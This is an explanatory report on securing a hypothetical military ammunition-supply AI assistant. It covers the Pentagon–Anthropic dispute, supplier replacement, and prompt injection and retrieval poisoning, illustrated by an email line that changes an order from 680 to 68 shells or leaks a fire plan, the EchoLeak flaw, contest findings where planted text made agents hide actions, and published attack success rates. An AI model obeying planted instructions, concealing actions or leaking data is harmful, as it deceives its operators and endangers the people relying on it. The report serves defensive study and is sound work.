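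In court, the government moved away from the claim that Anthropic could switch off a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. At a May hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

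Two federal courts reached different results because they applied different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside a designation made under a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to believe that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

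In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The 2018 law at issue covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. Even without a way to switch Claude off, Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny.

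Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

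The Pentagon's concern about updates is reasonable, but it applies to any supplier that trains the models it sells. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of this kind. The disagreement over use set the company apart, and the two sides differ on whether that makes later interference more likely. Testing each new version should reveal ordinary refusals but would be much less likely to reveal a deliberate backdoor, whichever company had planted it.

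The California ruling and the Washington designation were both in effect after the September decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

### How long it takes to replace a supplier

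The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, but it missed its own 180-day deadline, which fell at the start of September. In South Korea, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed a BBC report of 5 October that removal had taken longer than planned because Claude was part of several systems, including Maven. The change took about seven months, so if a supplier had stopped its service after 90 days' notice, the Pentagon could have faced a gap of about four months.

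Part of the difficulty is finding out where a model is used. Contractors had built Claude into some products and used it to create others. On 2 March, after the president's order, the US health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The invented division should list its own dependencies and possible alternatives before it signs a contract. It should also keep a set of old supply questions with known answers, so it can quickly compare a replacement with the model it has lost.

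A government can also make a supplier withdraw a model that the supplier wants to keep selling. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

It is unclear whether military users lost access. Older versions of Claude already on Pentagon systems should have kept working, since Anthropic had no way to shut them down. Users of the newest models were more at risk of losing access. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around April, but those reports don't establish whether the withdrawal affected that deployment.

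The withdrawal lasted 19 days, nearly twice the ten days for which the division plans to work by hand. Allied forces that rent American models have another reason to prepare for losing access, because the US government could cut them off even if they had no dispute with the supplier. A model on their own hardware would keep running if that happened.

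## Handling hostile text in reports and documents

A model running on a division's own hardware will still read text written by outsiders. Suppose a trucking contractor emails the division to say that a load of shells will arrive on Thursday, and an intruder with access to the contractor's mailbox has added a line telling the AI assistant to change the next ammunition order. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was supposed to treat only as data.

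### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Older software had a similar problem, which engineers have largely solved. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Well-built websites now send their own commands and the user's input to the database separately, so the database treats the input as data whatever it contains.

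Language models do not separate instructions from data, because the standing instructions, the officer's question and the contractor's email all reach the model as one text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this flaw may therefore never be completely fixed. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

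Military documents probably make the problem harder, because many of them are orders and a planted instruction can look much like a genuine one. A genuine order to deliver 680 shells by Wednesday is an instruction to a transport unit, so the assistant has to report it without acting on it.

### How hostile text gets in

Logistics staff can't stop reading outside text, because contractors send delivery times, ports send notices about delays, and allies report which bridges can carry heavy trucks.

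Checking the sender keeps out strangers but not an intruder using a partner's account. In the Russian campaign against companies carrying aid to Ukraine, intruders gained access to company mailboxes. Someone with that access could send hostile text from the correct address, as part of an existing conversation about a delivery.

Some assistants also read the open web. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored copies of Google search results by default, and some service members worry that this setting could corrupt its data. A stored copy still contains any hostile text that someone planted on the page before it was saved.

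The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a warning to American state and local governments, cites public reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and get into networks.

### From a contractor's email to a changed order

In the earlier example, the assistant drafted an order for 680 shells. A planted line could make it write 68 instead or send the division's fire plan to an outside address. The table shows each point the contractor's email passes through in the invented system and what could stop the attack there.

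| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The email comes from the contractor's real account | A fixed form for delivery details, with no room for free text |
| Storage | Software splits the email into passages and files them | Removing invisible text, recording the sender, holding odd messages for a person |
| Search | An officer asks about supplies, and the software retrieves the passage | Searching outside messages only when the question requires it |
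| Reading | The model reads the planted line with everything else | A filter, a label marking outside text, the model's training |
| Drafting | The model writes 68 instead of 680 | Ordinary software that recalculates the quantity from the records |
| Sending | The model asks a tool to email the fire plan | Software that refuses unapproved addresses |
| Review | The officer reads the draft order | Comparing the order with the source documents before signing |

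The fixed form is the simplest of these. A delivery notice needs little more than a date, a quantity and a vehicle number, and a box that accepts only numbers can't hold a sentence. Forms don't work for everything, though, because some reports need free text, such as an engineer's description of a damaged bridge.

Having an officer review drafts and letting only the officer send orders protects the order, but the assistant may already have sent the fire plan out before the officer sees a draft. Preventing that leak requires controls on what the assistant can access and send.

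### False records contain no instruction

The same email could do harm even if it contained no instructions. If it gave Thursday as the delivery date when no truck was coming, the assistant, working as designed, would repeat the date. A prompt injection filter would not catch this, just as it would not have caught the false stock figure of 1,200 shells.

Comparing a document with other records can catch false facts but miss planted instructions. Every fact in a contractor's email could be true, and a line planted in it could still cause the assistant to send out the fire plan.

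Staff who find a wrong order can look for its figure in the source documents. If a document contains the figure, someone has probably entered a false record. If the order is for 68 shells and no calculation from the documents gives 68, the cause is more likely to be a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model. Running the question again without the outside messages would help to tell which.

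### Planting documents in the retrieval store

Retrieval poisoning means planting false records or harmful instructions among the documents an assistant searches. It is much easier than poisoning a model's training data, because the attacker may only need to send an email that the software files automatically.

An attack with a planted passage works only if the search retrieves the passage and the passage then influences the answer. Because the search matches text by meaning, an attacker who can guess the question can write a passage that the search will retrieve. Supply questions are easy to guess because staff ask some of them every day, such as which battalion will run short first.

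In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question they wanted to corrupt, in collections of up to millions of texts, and got the wrong answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gave so little protection because the assistant retrieved only five passages per question, so all five could be planted ones. The rate for a supply assistant in 2026 could be quite different, since the study used general-knowledge questions that the attacker knew in advance and models older than today's.

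The invented division could avoid much of this risk by not using similarity search for its stock figures. Ordinary software can fetch each battalion's latest LOGSTAT by unit and date, so no contractor's message can take its place. Policy documents and route reports still need a search, but the software could limit how many passages come from one sender. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list approved sources, labels showing where each passage came from, and checks that it is still current.

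The labels also matter after an attack. If the contractor discovers that someone broke into its mailbox in March, the division needs to find and delete everything the account has sent since then. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, warns that planted text can enter an agent's memory and affect later tasks after the original source has gone. Staff may therefore also have to clear saved summaries and chat histories.

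### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails, files and chats. An attacker could exploit it just by sending an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything.

When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email and add it to the model's input. The planted text could then make the model put internal information into a web address. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, as it would to load a picture, which sent the information to the attacker. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.

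Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak is evidence that the attack worked on a widely used product, but there is no known theft.

This attack didn't require Copilot to have permission to send emails. A military buyer should check whether an assistant's answers can load anything from outside, including pictures and link previews. The Frontier Model Forum describes a protection that stops an agent from automatically opening any web address that isn't already publicly indexed. A classified network with no route to the internet would block this path, but planted text could still change an order there.

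### What a public contest found

The security company Gray Swan ran a contest in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios involved using software tools, writing code and operating a computer through its screen.

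In most scenarios, the planted text had to cause a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the model's final reply. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted line in a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A supply assistant could omit a shortage warning in the same way, and the officer would see an ordinary summary.

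The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

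The contest gave attackers more help than they would usually have. They could see the conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. An enemy with a stolen log of the assistant's conversations would have some of the same help, and could also spread an attack over several messages, which the contest didn't allow.

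### Filters, training and marking

The simplest filter blocks known phrases. David C advises against relying on this, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Attackers can also switch languages or swap letters for similar-looking ones, so software should convert text to a standard form before checking it.

Better filters use a second model trained on past attacks. They catch more, but they produce false alarms. If the hypothetical division received 2,000 outside messages a day and its filter wrongly stopped 1% of them, someone would have to read 20 harmless messages daily, and one of them might be about an urgent delivery. A filter trained on office email might produce more false alarms than that on military orders.

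Developers also train the model to put instructions from the system's operator above anything in a document. Buyers can't do much beyond choosing a model that has had this training and checking that it works.

They can do the marking themselves. The software labels outside text as data, and the standing instructions tell the model not to follow any orders in it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the best recent measurements for open-weight models, the kind the invented division would probably choose. Reflection, which has a Pentagon agreement for classified networks, ran 949 trials on each of 11 models. Every trial contained the same planted message, written as if it came from the user, asking for a harmful action. Reflection then repeated the trials with a short standing instruction to treat outside text as data.

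| Model | Attacks that worked without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam (Reflection's own) | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

The instruction had only small and mixed effects on how many ordinary tasks the models completed, so there is little reason to leave it out. It worked less well in a second set of 560 trials, where GPT-OSS-120B still followed the planted message 11.6% of the time.

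The choice of model made an even bigger difference. DeepSeek's models did badly in the US government's tests in 2025, but its V4.1 Flash never obeyed the message. The Pentagon can't use it without a waiver. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has no such restriction, but it would be a poor choice for reading contractors' emails without other protection.

All of these figures are for one fixed message. A real attacker would try something else when it failed, and defences that do well against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates close to zero. Those tests had mostly used attacks designed before the defence existed.

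### Success rates for 2026 models

Since then, some developers have started to publish results from tests against attackers that adapt. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September.

Fable 5.1 did very well against known attacks. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its contests and ran them against several companies' models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Gray Swan did the testing, but Anthropic published the results and has an interest in the comparison.

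Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns which attacks work. The filter listed in the table checks text from tools before the model acts on it. For web browsing, a second filter blocks dangerous actions.

| Task for Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that worked | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, no filter | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
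| Writing code, with filter | 200 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen, with or without filter | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web, no filter | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 |
| Browsing the web, both filters | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Professional testers, not Shade, developed the browsing attacks against an older Claude model, so they are an easier test than the coding attacks. For coding, Anthropic used a stronger version of Shade that had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which a real attacker could rarely do. Even so, a filter that stops most attempts gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. The filter cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but saved only two of the scenarios.

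Fable 5.1 has a separate safety filter that passes some cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, attacks succeeded only on requests that the older model handled, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product ever switches models, and test every model it might switch to.

Models' resistance to hostile text while operating a computer seems to have improved a great deal during 2026. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The second figure matches 11 out of 14, so the test may have used the same 14 scenarios in which Fable 5.1 later failed only twice, though the attacker may have changed between the two tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than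 rivals* gives success rates against a still older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, but apparently for a different set of attacks.

Gains since September have been smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Reflection's Beam, from November, rarely obeyed planted text in any single attempt, but Shade still succeeded in most scenarios when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

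None of these tests used military supply or planning tasks. *MA-Bench* (2026) measures operational planning by language models, and Drinkall measured legal and moral risks in military decisions, which are different questions. Armed forces may have tested their assistants against prompt injection without publishing the results. The closest published evidence for the ammunition assistant comes from civilian assistants that read email and use tools. It is unclear how well that evidence applies to text full of orders and abbreviations.

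### Checking the source and comparing reports

The division can also protect itself with checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Each battalion could sign its LOGSTAT with a secret key, and the software would then reject a forged report, or a real one that someone had changed on the way. It would still accept a false report from a clerk, or from an intruder who controlled the clerk's computer.

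As with the stock figures, a second report helps only if it comes from a separate source. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 5% chance of corrupting the contractor's delivery notices and a 5% chance of corrupting the depot's record of departing trucks. If the two are independent, the enemy has a 0.25% chance of corrupting both. If the depot copies its record from the contractor's notice, the chance is 5%, because any false entry in the notice also appears in the record.

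Ordinary software should compare any numbers or dates in the two reports, because a line planted in one report could make the assistant answer that they agree. An officer has to compare written descriptions, such as those of a damaged bridge, and should read the original reports instead of the assistant's summaries.

Checking everything this way would take up much of the time the assistant saves. The division could reserve these checks for changes that would do the most harm, such as a new delivery point, a closed road, or a difference of more than one day's firing between the order and the stock records. An order for 68 shells instead of 680 would create such a difference, because the battalion fires at least 210 a day.

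## Limiting what the assistant can see and do

Some hostile text will get past every filter, and the harm it does depends on what the assistant can access. A US Army review of Next Generation Command and Control, the battlefield platform that soldiers later tested at Fort Irwin, showed how easily a new system can end up with almost no limits on access.

### The Army's battlefield platform

The platform pools data on artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions for use by many companies' applications. In 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

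Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that any authorised user of the prototype system could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. "We cannot control who sees what", wrote Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, in an internal memo on 5 September 2025. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access unnoticed, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

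The missing controls made each other's effects worse, because one stolen account would have exposed everything and, without a log, nobody could have worked out afterwards what the thief had read. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir replied that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, which doesn't answer the complaint about access and logging across the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that many issues had taken only days or weeks to fix, and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities. The word "immediately"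 in Collins's headline is therefore slightly inaccurate.

None of these replies explained how the platform would decide who could see what. That October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees Army networks, still described attribute-based access control as something the Army wanted to achieve, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. It compares facts about the user, such as clearance and unit, with labels on the data. This works only if someone has labelled the data, and Rey was also asking how to do that.

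The Army has since become stricter about the applications. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation, told Axios that each one goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it in operations. Officials also said they had excluded vendors that couldn't meet the security requirements. Much less is publicly known about whether the Army has fixed the access controls and logging.

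Meanwhile the platform is growing. In June 2026 the Army settled on one shared data layer, led by Anduril with Palantir and Raft (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). In late July the Army declared the platform "ready to scale", although Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division had tested it, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). III Armored Corps began receiving only the network and computing equipment in September, while I Corps was to get the data and applications as well, starting in October (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). Nine companies won contracts that month to build more applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

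It is unclear how fast the rest of the Army will follow. I Corps' commander said that equipping the whole corps by the end of fiscal year 2027 depended on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no schedule showing when each unit would be equipped. According to the GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), when the Army evaluated a test held early in 2026, it left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

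A shared data layer is a good place to enforce permissions, because every application gets its data there. For the same reason, a mistake in those permissions could affect all the applications at once.

### Searching only what the user may read

The invented ammunition assistant would repeat the Army's mistake if it searched with its own account. That account would need access to every battalion's records and all the fire plans, so a clerk with no right to open a fire plan could ask the assistant for a summary of one. The software has to apply the clerk's permissions before the model receives any text, because anything in the model's input can appear in its answer, even if the model has been told to keep fire plans from clerks.

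The software stores a label with each document, giving its classification, the unit it belongs to and the allies who may see it. Each passage keeps its document's label, and the search considers only passages that the user may open. Searching first and removing forbidden passages afterwards works less well. If the five closest passages all came from a fire plan that a clerk may not open, the clerk would get nothing, even if the sixth was a supply rule that answered the question.

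The software should check permissions again for every question, so that an officer who leaves the division on Monday can't search its fire plans on Tuesday. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that if a system checks permissions only when it starts up, an attacker can exploit an out-of-date approval.

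Saved answers also need labels. A summary of a fire plan can be as sensitive as the plan, and people who can't open the plan could read the summary in a shared chat history.

Strict permissions can also make an answer wrong. Suppose a transport planner is allowed to read logistics status reports (LOGSTATs) but not fire plans, and asks the assistant how many shells a battalion will lack when the convoy arrives in four days. The planner gets an answer of 200, based only on the LOGSTATs, while the logistics officer, who is also allowed to read the fire plan, gets 380. If the planner loads trucks for 200, the battalion will be 180 shells short.

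One solution is for ordinary software to read the fire plan and give the planner only the total. Someone who sees the total, 380, could still infer that the battalion will be firing more than usual, but the planner can't load the right trucks without that number. For users who don't need the total, the assistant should at least warn that its answer may leave out records.

Permissions on individual documents don't prevent aggregation, because a user may be allowed to see all of the individually harmless facts that together reveal an offensive. Limiting how many units' records one person can search in a day would slow this down.

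### Giving each tool as little access as possible

The five countries' agencies stress least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. They describe an imaginary organisation whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews those permissions after the first day, and other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

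Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with more power than the person misusing it. In the invented division, a clerk who isn't allowed to order shells might get the assistant to order them. To prevent this, each tool should check the requester's permissions instead of the assistant's.

The tools should also be narrow. A general database tool would let the model run any query it wrote, including one that changed a stock figure. A better tool accepts a battalion's name and a date, and returns one number. It uses a read-only database account, so the database would reject a change even if the tool had a fault.

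In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to write almost anywhere. The ammunition assistant should therefore send its logs to a separate system where it can add entries but not delete them.

If several agents share one secret key, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them, and investigators can't tell which agent did what. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity. The Frontier Model Forum suggests going further by granting each permission only for the task that needs it and withdrawing it straight afterwards. That would be a nuisance for hourly jobs, such as checking stocks, but would suit rare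 ones, such as sharing a delivery plan with an ally.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Ammunition supply doesn't qualify, so on this advice the assistant should keep drafting orders and leave the officer to send them. The Australian Signals Directorate published the guidance on 1 May 2026, the same day the Pentagon said in a press release that there were hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was a co-author of the guidance.

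### Keeping outside text away from the tools

An agent is most likely to leak private data if it can read that data, read text from outsiders and send messages out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should have all three abilities. An ammunition assistant that can read fire plans, read contractors' emails and send email has all three. If any one were removed, an instruction hidden in a contractor's email could not make the assistant send out the fire plan. It might still make the assistant change an order from 680 shells to 68, since that requires no outside message.

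Using two models would help with both problems. A reader model, with no tools and no access to other documents, opens the contractor's email and fills in a date, a quantity and a vehicle number. Ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit those fields, and the main model receives only the three entries. An instruction planted in the email could still make the reader model enter a false date, but it couldn't reach the main model.

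CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends this idea. Suppose the officer asks the assistant to find the contractor's new delivery date and send it to the depot.

1. A model that sees only the officer's request writes a short program. The program finds the contractor's latest email, extracts the date, looks up the depot's address and sends the date there.
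2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time. When it needs the date, it gives the email to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The software keeps a record of where each value came from. The date came from an outside email, and the address came from the division's own directory.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks the division's rules. One rule might allow messages only to addresses from the directory, and another might forbid sending anything taken from a fire plan.

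A line planted in the email asking for the fire plan would have no effect, because the program has no step that fetches the plan and the email can't add one. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, but it depends on people writing the right rules and doesn't check whether the date is true.

This protection reduces what the assistant can do. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on office tasks such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings. It completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. If those rates applied to the invented division's 100 supply requests a day, staff would have to process seven more by hand. At 12 requests per person per day, this would take one person a little over half a day.

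CaMeL has trouble with tasks where the next step depends on what a document says. If the contractor had split the load between two trucks and put the details in an attachment, a program written to extract a single date might fail. This limitation would probably matter little to the division, whose routine supply requests are fairly predictable, but it would matter more to theatre-level planners, who often follow a lead from one report to the next.

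### Permissions for the ammunition assistant

The table divides the invented assistant into parts with different permissions.

| Part | What it can read | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | One outside message at a time | Fill in fixed fields | Use tools or see other records |
| Stock lookup | LOGSTATs and depot stocks that the user may open | Return numbers | Change a record |
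| Demand calculator | Fire plans | Return the number of shells needed | Return the plan's text |
| Route planner | Road conditions from a fixed list, available trucks | Propose a route and trucks | Reserve trucks |
| Main model | The user's question and the other parts' results | Request lookups, write drafts | Open outside messages or send anything |
| Sending tool | An order the officer has signed | Send it to units on a list | Send an unsigned or altered order |

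The stock lookup returns only numbers because an intruder on a clerk's computer could plant instructions for the assistant in a LOGSTAT's remarks. Engineers' reports need a similar limit. The reader model could sort each bridge report into "open", "light vehicles only" or "closed", and the officer could open the original for details.

This arrangement takes more work to build than one model with access to everything, and it makes the assistant less flexible. For example, an officer couldn't ask it to compare the wording of two contractors' emails. The division could offer a separate chat assistant for that, with no access to stocks or fire plans.

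### Choosing what a person must approve

Having a person approve everything the assistant does would take a lot of staff time. If the assistant made 500 requests a day, including lookups, approving them at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours without a break. Half a minute is also too short to compare an order with the documents behind it. If each check took five minutes, the division would need more than five people working eight-hour days.

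People who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests may start approving them without checking. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can create an illusion of oversight, and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel. The five countries' agencies want human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

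The division could decide based on whether staff can undo an action before it does harm and whether the action sends anything outside the headquarters. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Request | Number a day | Approval | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure | 360 | None, but with a daily limit per user | 0 |
| Change a draft | 40 | None until someone sends the draft | 0 |
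| Send a routine order | 90 | 90 seconds each | 135 minutes |
| Send an unusual order | 10 | 10 minutes each, with the source documents | 100 minutes |

This review takes 235 minutes, compared with 250 minutes for approving all 500 requests at 30 seconds each, and it allows 10 minutes for each of the riskiest orders. Ninety seconds is enough for a routine order only if ordinary software has already checked the quantity, the road and the delivery point. An order that fails any of these checks is treated as unusual.

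An attacker who knew the limits could try to stay below them. If any order for more than 210 shells counted as unusual, ten orders for 200 each would pass as routine, and the first five would exhaust the depot's stock of 900. The software should therefore add up each day's orders for a battalion and apply the limit to the total.

Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the order itself, showing the quantity, the destination and any difference from the stock records. If the model summarized the order instead, a planted instruction could make it describe an order for 68 shells as an order for 680. Attackers in the Gray Swan contest similarly hid harmful actions from users.

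### What an isolated network keeps out

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an outsider can't attack its servers directly, and a planted instruction can't make the assistant send a fire plan to an outside web address.

A supply assistant on an air-gapped network still needs delivery notices, road reports, software updates and new versions of the model from outside, and any of these could carry something harmful. People also cross the gap, with their own accounts and sometimes with storage devices. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, described one such case in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious software spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified networks.

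The division could run the reader model on the unclassified network, where contractors' emails would stay. Only dates, quantities and vehicle numbers would cross to the network with the fire plans, and equipment that physically allows data to flow in only one direction could carry them. Orders to contractors would still have to leave that network, and an officer could approve each one at a separate exit.

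Isolation can also delay data. If new entries reached the isolated system only every six hours, the route planner might send trucks to a bridge that had closed five hours earlier. Urgent road closures would need a faster method, such as having a soldier type in reports received by radio.

### When the attacker gets inside

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised a well-defended simulated company network, the institute's hardest, without human help. The institute had given this network stronger security than its earlier ones and hadn't planted a way in.

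GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, so an attacker could afford many attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

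Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. The result shows how far an attacker might get if nobody intervened and they already had a foothold, which an infected update or a stolen account could provide. It doesn't show that the models could get into a military network from the internet, or stay hidden from people watching it.

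Pentagon policy assumes that intruders may get inside its network. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) explains that under the zero trust model, a system never automatically trusts users or devices, even inside the organisation's network. The DoD CIO's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) calls for continuously checking users, inspecting devices at each request, and labelling data. The Army prototype in Chiulli's memo fell well short of this because a single login gave access to everything.

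For the ammunition assistant, the most important step is to keep the power to sign orders and control database access off its server. The officer's signing key could be on a smart card that the officer inserts to approve each order, and the stock database could check every user's permissions itself. An intruder who took over the server could then read whatever passed through it and alter drafts, but couldn't sign an order or copy the whole database at once. The intruder would see more records the longer they stayed, so the division would still need to notice the break-in quickly.

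## Testing, authorising and monitoring the system

Before a US division could use the ammunition assistant, an official would have to sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the risk that remains after the developers have limited what the assistant can see and do. The official would need evidence that these limits work, and somebody would have to keep checking them afterwards.

The Pentagon's chief information officer describes how to gather that evidence in the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). This second version, released that July, mainly added protections for the model itself, alongside those for the computers that run it.

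### Rating the possible harm

The process starts with separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each rating is low if a failure would do limited harm, moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The ratings below are suggestions for the invented assistant.

| Security goal | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | Fire plans and routes would show an enemy where and when to attack |
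| Integrity | High | A false stock figure could leave the guns without shells |
| Availability | Moderate | Staff can do the work by hand for ten days |

For each security goal, such as confidentiality, the system takes the highest rating of any information in it. A single logistics status report (LOGSTAT) might need only a moderate confidentiality rating, but the fire plans raise the whole assistant's rating to high. Removing the plans would make the assistant cheaper to protect, but the assistant would then underestimate how many shells the battalions need.

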